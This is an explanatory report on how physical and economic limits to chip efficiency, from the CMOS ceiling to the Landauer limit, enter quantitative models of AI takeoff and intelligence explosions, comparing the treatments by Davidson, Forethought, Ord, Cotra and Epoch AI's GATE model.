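# Hardware efficiency limits in models of AI takeoff

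## Takeoff, effective compute and the ways AI can speed up its own progress

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it, or to far surpassing humans at it. Models of takeoff estimate how long this would last if AI systems did more and more of the research that produces better AI. A period in which AI progress accelerates because AI does this research is called an intelligence explosion. Chips matter in these models because AI runs on them and they can become only so efficient. If chips can improve only another hundredfold, does that limit an intelligence explosion?

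*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the energy efficiency of chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if chips approach the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must release as heat.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design better ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement over whether this process has already begun. Some observers see its early stages in the way AI researchers now use AI tools, while others see mundane tools used within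 workflows that humans direct.

Forecasts also differ on when takeoff starts and ends. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, and defined a "fast takeoff" as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now think a takeoff that fast is very unlikely, because compute is scarce and a new model takes about three months to train. They note that takeoff still lasts months even under very aggressive assumptions.

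### Effective compute

Modellers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Training an AI system takes so many FLOP that people talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold gain is 2 OOMs.

A raw count of FLOP leaves out software. Better training algorithms reach the same result with less computation, and Davidson treats that saving as if it were extra computation: one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For the largest training run this gives

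effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on FLOP.

The middle term, FLOP/$, is hardware efficiency in the economist's sense, the number of operations a dollar buys. Engineers also care about FLOP/J, the number of operations per joule of energy. Cheaper manufacturing, for example, raises FLOP/$ without changing FLOP/J.

The three terms multiply, so their OOMs add. If software improves 1,000-fold, chips improve 100-fold in FLOP/$ and spending rises 10-fold, effective compute rises by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 OOMs. Without the chip improvement, it would still rise by 4 OOMs.

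Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes about 4 OOMs more effective compute than training AI able to do 20% of them, with anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The missing 2 OOMs, a hundredfold improvement in chips, would cover half of that gap on his best guess. They would cover a quarter of it if the gap is 8 OOMs, and all of it with a factor of ten to spare if the gap is 1 OOM.

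This accounting depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train fully human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020, and that software progress only reduces that amount. The framework does not include new paradigms. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, Ord (2026) raises the related concern that even a system with unlimited effective compute might do poorly in domains that lack a clear way to rate its answers.

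### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop here is a cycle in which better AI improves one input to AI, which in turn makes AI better. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three such loops, which differ considerably in how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. The main delay is training the next model, but techniques applied to an already trained model take much less time.

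In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Better chips provide more computation, which allows more and better AI labour for the next round of chip research. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but adopting a new manufacturing process takes months, and new chips have little effect until many have been made. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year, based on how fast NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled.

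The chip production loop increases the number of chips but not their quality. In this loop, robots mine the raw materials, then build and run the factories, though new factories take years to complete.

A hundredfold limit on chip quality therefore caps only the chip technology loop, and it may not be the first limit to slow progress. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research, because software research is entirely virtual and happens inside the companies that build AI. Much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and chip experiments have to happen in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it also needs advanced robotics.

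Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion by how many of the loops are needed to start one. In a software intelligence explosion, software improvements are enough on their own, with the stock of chips held fixed. If they aren't enough, software and chip technology together might drive an "AI-technology" explosion. If those two also fall short, adding chip production might produce a "full-stack" explosion. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at roughly 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, setting aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

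The odds rise because each added loop helps, and because the argument for the production loop is unusually simple. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the inputs at least doubles the output unless raw materials run short. The paper's odds are rough judgements, though, and are best read as a ranking.

Different feedback loops can also drive progress at different times. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 OOMs, and AI then improves more gradually until chip research and new factories speed it up again. How much chips can still improve would matter a great deal in that scenario, and much less if software kept improving by itself.

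### When a loop speeds up

Automating research gives a one-off jump in speed. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the extra research labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Economists already had a model for the second of these. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, holds that researchers produce technology, that each advance makes the next one harder, and that steady progress therefore needs a growing research workforce. Ord gives its central equation as

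dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology (software efficiency, in what follows) and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures duplicated effort. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of their work overlaps. The exponent β, which is above zero, captures ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate halves by the time A quadruples. Under these assumptions, a fixed human workforce can't sustain even exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

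AI can speed up its own progress because AIs that do research run on compute, and better software lets the same compute run more of them. Davidson gives an example, reproduced on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which a developer trains a human-level AI on 10^32 FLOP of effective compute over four months. A tenth of the computing power used for training would then be enough to run 100 million copies.

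Ord writes this as L = C × A, where C is the compute that goes to research, and assumes that AI does all the work. Putting it into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, this rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

Most of the literature compresses this comparison into one number, the returns to research, or r: the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation makes r equal to λ/β, so λ > β is the same condition as r > 1. (Ord gives the letter r to the exponent 1+λ−β. That is a different number, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

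Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs, and after the next doubling they can run four. The pace of later doublings depends on how many more papers each one takes than the last. The table adds the corresponding values of r and the borderline case.

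| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed triple each time (r ≈ 0.63) | Papers needed double each time (r = 1) | Papers needed grow by half each time (r ≈ 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

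Research gets harder in every column. Progress still accelerates in the last one because the workforce doubles each time, while the work required grows by only 50%.

Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software then improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, and progress keeps slowing after that. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so the same 30-fold gain takes about two and a half months.

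Taken literally, the accelerating column of the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. One problem is that the equation lets improvements feed back instantly, while real loops have a generation time, the time it takes to go around once. Ord proves that a quantity can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, though growth can be faster than exponential without this.

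Ord also has reservations about what the model measures. When A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of AI labour, in which more and more copies of equally clever AI researchers run on the same chips. An explosion of intelligence itself might go further, but nobody has a good equation for it.

### What a limit on chips could do

A limit on chips might prevent acceleration, slow it down, or determine where it ends. The equation helps to keep these apart.

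A fixed stock of chips does not rule out a software explosion in this model. With C fixed, acceleration depends on λ and β, neither of which includes the amount of compute, so whether the explosion happens depends on the size of r. However, the equation treats labour as the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute to run experiments, and Forethought lists a fixed supply of it as one of two major obstacles to a software explosion, the other being the months that each training run takes. Hardware limits are more likely to prevent an AI-technology explosion, because better chips partly drive it and the returns to chip research must fall as chips near their limit.

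Compute affects the speed of software research through the term C^λ. A hundred times more compute makes software research a hundred times faster if λ = 1, and ten times faster if λ = 0.5. If chips stopped improving, software research would not get that speedup unless someone built more chips. Ord also describes a speed limit unrelated to chip efficiency. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, accelerating growth settles into a steady, very fast exponential.

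The semi-endogenous equation has no ceiling. Diminishing returns slow the growth of A but never stop it, so a modeller who believes in a hardware ceiling has to add one. Ord illustrates such a ceiling with the logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If chip efficiency followed this curve and could improve a hundredfold, its growth rate would be 90% of the unrestrained rate after a tenfold gain and half of it after a fiftyfold gain.

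Davidson and colleagues also point out that a loop that starts further below the ceiling has more time to accelerate, so it reaches a higher top speed before it slows. A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings, while a millionfold gain is about twenty.

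## How much better chips could become

The hundredfold and millionfold figures both refer to energy efficiency (FLOP/J). The hundredfold figure is an engineering estimate for the kind of chip in use today. The millionfold figure comes from a law of physics and includes the hundredfold gain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, explains where both figures come from.

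### The limit for today's kind of chip

Forethought takes the hundredfold figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS chips could become. Nearly all current processors use CMOS, which represents bits by electric charge. A conventional CMOS chip turns most of the stored energy into heat whenever a bit changes.

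Ho and colleagues count two costs for each operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

They leave out leakage current because they calculate that it would usually be far smaller. For everything else, they estimate the range where the best possible CMOS chip might fall.

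| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^−11 F/m | 2 × 10^−10 F/m |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

With every quantity at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 J per operation, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Their result is lower because in many draws one of the two energies is well above its midpoint and makes up most of the total.

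Wires matter because miniaturisation improves them less than it improves transistors. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Earlier estimates of the CMOS limit mostly ignored wires.

Ho and colleagues compare this ceiling, which is for 4-bit numbers, with the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023 that performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J on 16-bit numbers. To convert the ceiling to 16 bits, they assume that doubling the number of bits quadruples the energy per operation, since multiplying two N-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about N² steps. The 16-bit ceiling is then a sixteenth of the 4-bit one, or 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 2.3 OOMs higher.

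Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by a further 50- to 1,000-fold, with a 50% chance that progress stops before about 200-fold.

"The current paradigm" also has a narrow meaning here, because their definition of CMOS excludes connections that use light, carbon nanotube wires, and processors that compute inside their memory. A chip that used any of these could exceed the estimate without breaking any law of physics, so chipmakers would need a different design, but not new physics, to improve on today's chips by more than 200-fold.

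### The Landauer limit

The millionfold figure starts from the cost of forgetting. To erase a bit is to set it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Landauer's principle says that this releases at least

k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 J. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, which Forethought rounds down to 3 × 10^20.

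The next step is to estimate how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits, and if the answer has only 8 bits, the other 8 are lost. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J.

Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The efficiency ceiling is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, rounded down to about 6 in the headline figure. Reversible computing could in principle exceed this ceiling because it avoids erasing information.

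### Is the starting level right?

As a check, the table compares the efficiency of Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 AI chip, with both ceilings, using NVIDIA's published specifications. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of these chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including its share of the other equipment. Efficiency here is the chip's speed divided by that power. For the Landauer limit, the table scales Forethought's ten erasures in proportion to the number of bits, to 20 at 16 bits and 5 at 4 bits.

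| Number format | Operations per second, per chip | FLOP/J | Headroom to the CMOS estimate | Headroom to the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 180-fold (2.3 OOMs) | 7.0 OOMs |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^12 | 170-fold (2.2 OOMs) | 6.6 OOMs |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 340-fold (2.5 OOMs) | 6.6 OOMs |

Forethought's calculation uses 8-bit numbers and starts from 10^13, which is close to Rubin's 7 × 10^12. The difference changes the headroom by less than 0.2 OOMs, so the starting level is reasonable. But the table can't be used to measure how much chips have improved since the H100, because Ho and colleagues divided by the chip's power alone, while NVIDIA's figure includes the power of a whole site.

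Precision matters mostly because it is easy to compare figures for different number formats by mistake. Rubin performs almost nine times as many operations per joule on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, although each operation does less. Comparing the 4-bit ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with the H100's 16-bit efficiency would suggest 3,400-fold headroom instead of 207-fold. If both figures use the same format, the choice of format changes the estimated headroom by about a factor of two.

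Rubin also provides a rough test of the rule that halving the number of bits cuts energy use to a quarter. Going from 16 to 8 bits raises its efficiency 4.4-fold, close to the fourfold gain the rule implies, but going from 8 to 4 bits only doubles it. This is why the 4-bit row shows the most room for improvement under the CMOS estimate.

### How firm is the ceiling?

The figure of ten erasures per operation is much less well supported than the starting level. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which estimates how much computation civilisation's energy could support, warns that one floating-point operation changes many individual bits, so the limit in FLOP/J is much lower than the limit in erasures per joule.

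Counting logic gates gives a rough estimate of how many bits a multiplier erases. A conventional gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) calculates a multiplier's Landauer limit by counting the minimum heat once per gate. Among the 8-bit designs it lists, one needs 49 gates and another 344. Using those gate counts, the headroom above Forethought's starting level falls from 6.5 OOMs to between 5.0 and 5.9. A circuit that erased only ten bits would have to keep most of its intermediate results, which is already part of the way to reversible computing.

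Reliability takes even more energy. The Landauer limit does not account for speed or errors. Heat makes electrons jiggle, and if the energy barrier that holds a bit in place is too low, the bit will sometimes flip by itself. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 1 to 2 OOMs more energy than the Landauer minimum. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (2019) reaches a similar figure by a different method: at the error rates of modern chips, nearly every elementary operation must release at least 30 k_B T of heat if the circuit works in the usual way, which is about 43 times the Landauer minimum.

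Applying that cost to each erased bit gives the following headroom above 10^13 FLOP/J.

| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | At the Landauer limit | At 30 k_B T per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Forethought) | 6.5 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 49 (simpler multiplier) | 5.9 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
| 344 (more complex multiplier) | 5.0 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |

Even the lowest entry in the table is more than a 2,000-fold improvement, well above the central CMOS estimate. But the table leaves out the energy needed to move data along wires, which Ho and colleagues include.

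Work on real memory circuits also suggests that the Landauer limit is hard to reach. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment in which a cell of the type found in ordinary computer memory did not reach the limit, and became less efficient as the erasure was made more accurate. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) finds that CMOS circuits operate far from the limit, largely because the capacitors that store the bit release heat when they discharge. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) explains that erasing quickly generally adds more heat. These results concern particular devices, so a different device might do better.

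Temperature makes little difference overall. At 100°C, about the hottest that processors run, the limit on efficiency is 20% lower than at 300 K, a change of 0.1 OOMs. Cooling a chip to 77 K with liquid nitrogen would cut the energy needed for each erasure on the chip itself to about a quarter. But a refrigerator would have to pump the heat out into a warm room, and even a perfect one would use as much energy as the cooling saved, so a net gain would require colder surroundings.

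Shankar (2023), in slides for EES2, a programme on the energy efficiency of computing, gives a higher estimate than Forethought's, with headroom of up to 8 OOMs for microelectronic systems in general. Still, 6 OOMs looks more like an outer bound for computers that erase information than a level engineers should expect to reach. If reliability takes as much energy as these estimates suggest, 4 or 5 OOMs is more plausible for such machines, and even that assumes engineers have largely solved the problem of wires.

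### Energy efficiency is not price

The equation for effective compute in the previous section uses FLOP/$, while these ceilings are all in FLOP/J. The two measures need not reach their limits at the same point, because most of the cost of computation is not energy.

According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000, at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid. The table varies these costs, over five years of use, while keeping the chip's speed the same.

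| Case | Chip | Electricity | Total | FLOP/$ relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 | 1 |
| 200 times the FLOP/J | $30,000 | $15 | $30,015 | 1.1 |
| Chip 80% cheaper | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 | 3.7 |
| Chip 80% cheaper and lasts ten years | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 5.5 |
| Free chip | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 11 |
| Free chip with 200 times the FLOP/J | $0 | $15 | $15 | 2,200 |

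Using the whole 200-fold headroom would raise FLOP/$ by only 10% if the chip's speed and price stayed the same. But designers would probably use much of the saving to make the chip faster, which would raise FLOP/$ by more.

The last row gives the upper limit. If electricity prices stay the same and FLOP/J can improve at most 200-fold, FLOP/$ can rise at most 2,200-fold, or 3.3 OOMs, and reaching that limit would require free chips. Ho and colleagues make the more general point that energy costs limit how much computation a fixed budget can buy, however cheap manufacturing becomes.

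An 80% price cut is about the size of NVIDIA's margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a more recent chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and parts lost when packaging fails about $1,000. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, costs $900. That is under 3% of a $35,000 selling price, so better manufacturing of the die alone could do little to lower the chip's price.

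NVIDIA does not keep the whole difference as profit, because the margin also has to pay for research, software and networking, which Epoch AI leaves out of the $6,400. Competition could still lower prices a good deal without any technical progress. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay close to the cost of production. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. Part of that gap is NVIDIA's margin, and an outside customer would probably not have got Google's price. This kind of gain also happens only once, because a margin can't fall below zero for long.

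Recent trends in the two measures look similar. Performance per dollar of chip spending has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with much of the rise coming when NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over the market. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency grew by about 40% a year. These numbers cover different periods and sets of chips, and the two trends may diverge as FLOP/J approaches its ceiling.

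*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses FLOP/J to get a clean estimate for each feedback loop. When a reader questioned this choice, one of the paper's authors agreed that chip technology can improve in ways that FLOP/J misses, but maintained that the total for chip technology and chip production together was still right.

Total computing power is energy efficiency (FLOP/J) multiplied by the energy used per second. Cheaper chips let people use more of the available energy, and Forethought counts that gain under chip production, which it treats as limited by energy supply. Once chips use all the available energy, only a higher FLOP/J can increase total computing power.

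However, the split between the loops does change, because if AI designed chips that were much cheaper to make, a company with a fixed budget could buy more of them well before robots built new factories. An AI-technology explosion could therefore gain more from chip research than the FLOP/J figures imply, as long as existing factories could supply the extra chips and there was power to run them.

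### When further gains stop paying

Chip research might also stop being worth its cost before chips reach either the CMOS limit or the Landauer limit. For the H100 buyer, a tenfold improvement in FLOP/J saves $2,700 on electricity, about 8% of the total cost. The next tenfold improvement saves $270, and the one after that $27. If lower electricity bills were the only benefit, few buyers would pay much for the second tenfold improvement, and the CMOS limit would hardly matter.

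The incentive to improve efficiency is much stronger when power is scarce. A data centre that can't get more than 100 megawatts doubles its computing power every time FLOP/J doubles, however cheap the electricity is. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) per megawatt for its Rubin system as for the previous generation. This is a seller's claim about one favourable workload, but the decision to advertise it suggests that customers care about more than the electricity bill. The economic stopping point therefore depends on what is in short supply, and can move even if physics and technology stay the same.

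Even within the current paradigm, energy would not stop training runs from growing for a long time. Ho and colleagues imagine a year-long run that uses as much energy as the world used in 2021. At their CMOS ceiling, it could perform about 10^35 operations on 16-bit numbers, roughly ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The cost of so many chips and the difficulty of making them work together could stop a developer well before that.

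## How takeoff models represent a hardware ceiling

Some takeoff models, such as Forethought's toy model of a software explosion, hold hardware fixed and so don't need a ceiling. Others take a forecast of chip prices as an input. The more detailed models let research spending improve chips, so the modeller has to decide how much that research still achieves as chips approach their limit.

### A price forecast that levels off

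Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, forecasts when someone could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes the approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra first uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then estimates when someone could obtain that much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament, says the date is based on forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency.

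Hardware prices are set outside the model, so AI in the model cannot speed up chip research. A ceiling can only make computation in later years more expensive than it would be without one.

According to Davidson, Cotra extrapolates past trends to forecast that FLOP/$ will double every 2.5 years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of a draft of Davidson's report, likewise describes her hardware forecast as a steady exponential. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* adds that, in her forecast, the price of computation levels off after falling about 6 orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. These descriptions are compatible if the steady growth comes first and the levelling off later.

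At that steady pace, FLOP/$ would reach the 6-OOM ceiling in about 50 years, around 2070. Davidson gives 2053 as the median date for human-level AI in Cotra's model. By then FLOP/$ would have improved by about 4 OOMs, leaving it a hundredfold below the ceiling. The ceiling therefore has little effect on her median date, though it would delay AI in scenarios where training takes so much computation that nobody could afford it before the 2070s. A ceiling at 3 OOMs would affect the median date more, because FLOP/$ would stop improving around 2045.

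Six OOMs is also generous. The upper limit in the previous section was only 3.3 OOMs above the H100's level, even with free chips. After accounting for progress between 2020 and the H100, reaching Cotra's ceiling would still require much cheaper electricity or a successor to today's kind of chip.

A forecaster can also limit a physical feature of the chip and work out the effect on performance. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that miniaturisation will probably stop when key transistor dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, or before. It combines a model of how chip features change over time with a model of how performance depends on them. In a separate interactive forecast, Epoch AI lets users set hardware price-performance, alongside investment, algorithmic progress and the compute that training requires.

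Forecasts from outside have the advantage that anyone can check them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox checked them in 2025, using data that earlier forecasters lacked, and found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated annual growth in effective compute. Faster growth in effective compute does not necessarily bring a hardware ceiling closer, because higher spending and better software also raise effective compute without making chips more efficient.

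### Chip research inside the model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model replaces the price forecast with a simulation of chip research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three core production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function is a formula that calculates output from capital, labour, effective compute, the share of tasks that AI has automated, and a measure of overall productivity. The three outputs determine the amount of capital, compute and automation in the next time step.

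This creates the chip technology loop described earlier. Better chips also raise economic output, and with it the money available for training.

Davidson fits a semi-endogenous growth model to past data to estimate how much chips improve. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research leads to about five doublings of FLOP/$. In the model, annual spending grows faster once people "wake up" to AI's economic potential. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, after which he expects annual spending to grow by about 17% a year.

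If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending rises slowly, taking about eight years to reach 10% a year. FLOP/$ therefore doubles about every three years at first and faster later, even before counting any help from AI.

The model caps hardware research spending at 1% of world GDP. It also assumes that some research tasks need machines and equipment, so unlimited AI labour would not make research infinitely fast. Davidson's "wild guess" is that fully automating the cognitive work, with unlimited AIs but no extra equipment, would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. These assumptions limit how fast chips improve, but they do not set a maximum FLOP/$. Chips keep improving even at the spending cap, because each year's research adds to the cumulative total.

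Takeoff models need a ceiling because the fitted returns are so high. At five doublings of FLOP/$ per doubling of spending, a tenfold rise in cumulative spending raises FLOP/$ 100,000-fold, and a hundredfold rise raises it ten-billion-fold, which is far beyond any limit in the previous section. The returns were fitted to data on GPUs from 2006 to 2022, which can't be used to determine where such progress stops. Davidson addressed that question separately in his 2023 report, which is the source of the GATE model's procedure for estimating a maximum FLOP/$.

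### GATE's ceiling function

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how AI automation and the world economy affect each other. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to make people as well off as possible over the long run. More compute allows AI to automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute.

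GATE measures hardware efficiency, H, as the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips can perform. It grows according to

(dH/dt)/H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ) × (log Hmax − log H)/(log Hmax − log H₀).

The left side is the growth rate of hardware efficiency. Everything on the right before the last factor is the semi-endogenous equation from the first section, with annual spending on hardware research (I) replacing labour, θ replacing δ, and φ (how quickly improvements get harder to find) replacing β.

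The last factor represents the ceiling. H₀ is hardware efficiency at the start of the simulation, and Hmax is the highest level possible. Because the factor uses logarithms, it measures the share of the orders of magnitude between H₀ and Hmax that remains. It equals 1 at the start and falls to 0 when efficiency reaches Hmax.

By default, H₀ is 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar and Hmax is 10^23, so chips can improve by 5 orders of magnitude. After they improve by 2.5 orders of magnitude, the ceiling factor is 0.5 and, with the default φ of 0.0769, H^(−φ) is 64% of its starting value. Together, these reduce the rate at which chips improve for the same spending to about a third of the original.

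Higher research spending offsets little of this slowdown. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. Offsetting the ceiling factor alone at the halfway point would require about 140 times as much spending. *GATE* starts from $100 billion a year, so spending would have to reach $14 trillion a year, or about 13% of current world output.

This low λ is an important difference from Davidson's model. GATE uses his returns to hardware research, about 5.2, but applies them to research labour, which it assumes rises much less than proportionally with research spending. With no ceiling and steadily rising budgets, its default values give 1.8 doublings of FLOP/$ for each doubling of annual spending. Hardware efficiency would therefore approach the same ceiling more slowly in GATE than under Davidson's fitted returns.

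GATE also distinguishes the best new chip from the chips already in use. Hardware research improves only new chips, while better software makes all chips in use more useful. About 30% of the chips in use wear out or become obsolete each year. If chip technology reached its ceiling tomorrow, the average chip in use would keep improving for several years as new chips replaced old ones.

The table compares how the models treat hardware.

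| Model | Source of hardware progress | Limit | Default value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's toy model | None: hardware is fixed | None needed | None |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Forecast from outside | FLOP/$ levels off | About 6 OOMs above 2020 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Research, increasingly done by AI | Cap on research spending | 1% of world GDP |
| *GATE* | Research, paid for by the planner | FLOP/$ slows as it nears Hmax | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 5 OOMs above the start |

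### Where the default ceiling comes from

*GATE* bases its maximum on an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the best possible CMOS chips would perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. It assumes that the price of electricity could fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 × 10^24 operations per dollar, which the paper rounds down to 10^24. Dividing by a chip's assumed working life of ten years gives 10^23 operations per year per dollar.

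This calculation includes only the cost of electricity. The result is the most computation a dollar could buy if chips were free, so the real maximum must be lower.

The starting level is based on the H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. The paper gives a CMOS limit of only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits but uses the 4-bit figure in the multiplication. Using the 16-bit figure would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 and reduce the headroom from 5 orders of magnitude to 4.

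The assumed lifetime has the opposite effect. The ceiling calculation assumes that chips last ten years, but elsewhere GATE retires 30% of them each year, which implies an average life of a little over three years. Spreading the same computation over three years instead of ten would raise the annual figure by half an OOM. With both changes, the headroom is about 4.5 OOMs.

That is close to what the previous section's figures imply. At current electricity prices, the limit is a 2,200-fold improvement in FLOP/$. If electricity cost a tenth as much, the limit would be 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs. One OOM of GATE's headroom therefore depends on very cheap electricity rather than on chip design.

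GATE's documentation of the default says that other bottlenecks might stop progress before chips reach the limits on FLOP/J or joules per dollar, so it gives a wide range, from 10^21 to 10^25, or 3 to 7 OOMs of headroom. The lower half looks more plausible for CMOS chips, because the default already assumes free chips and a tenfold fall in electricity prices.

### A gradual slowdown or a sudden stop

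How progress slows can matter as much as where the ceiling is. Suppose chips have 2 OOMs of headroom and start by improving at 0.14 OOMs a year, or 38%, close to the recent trend in energy efficiency. Under a hard cap, they would improve at that rate for about 14 years and then stop. In GATE's form, progress slows from the start, and chips take about 10 years to get through half of the headroom.

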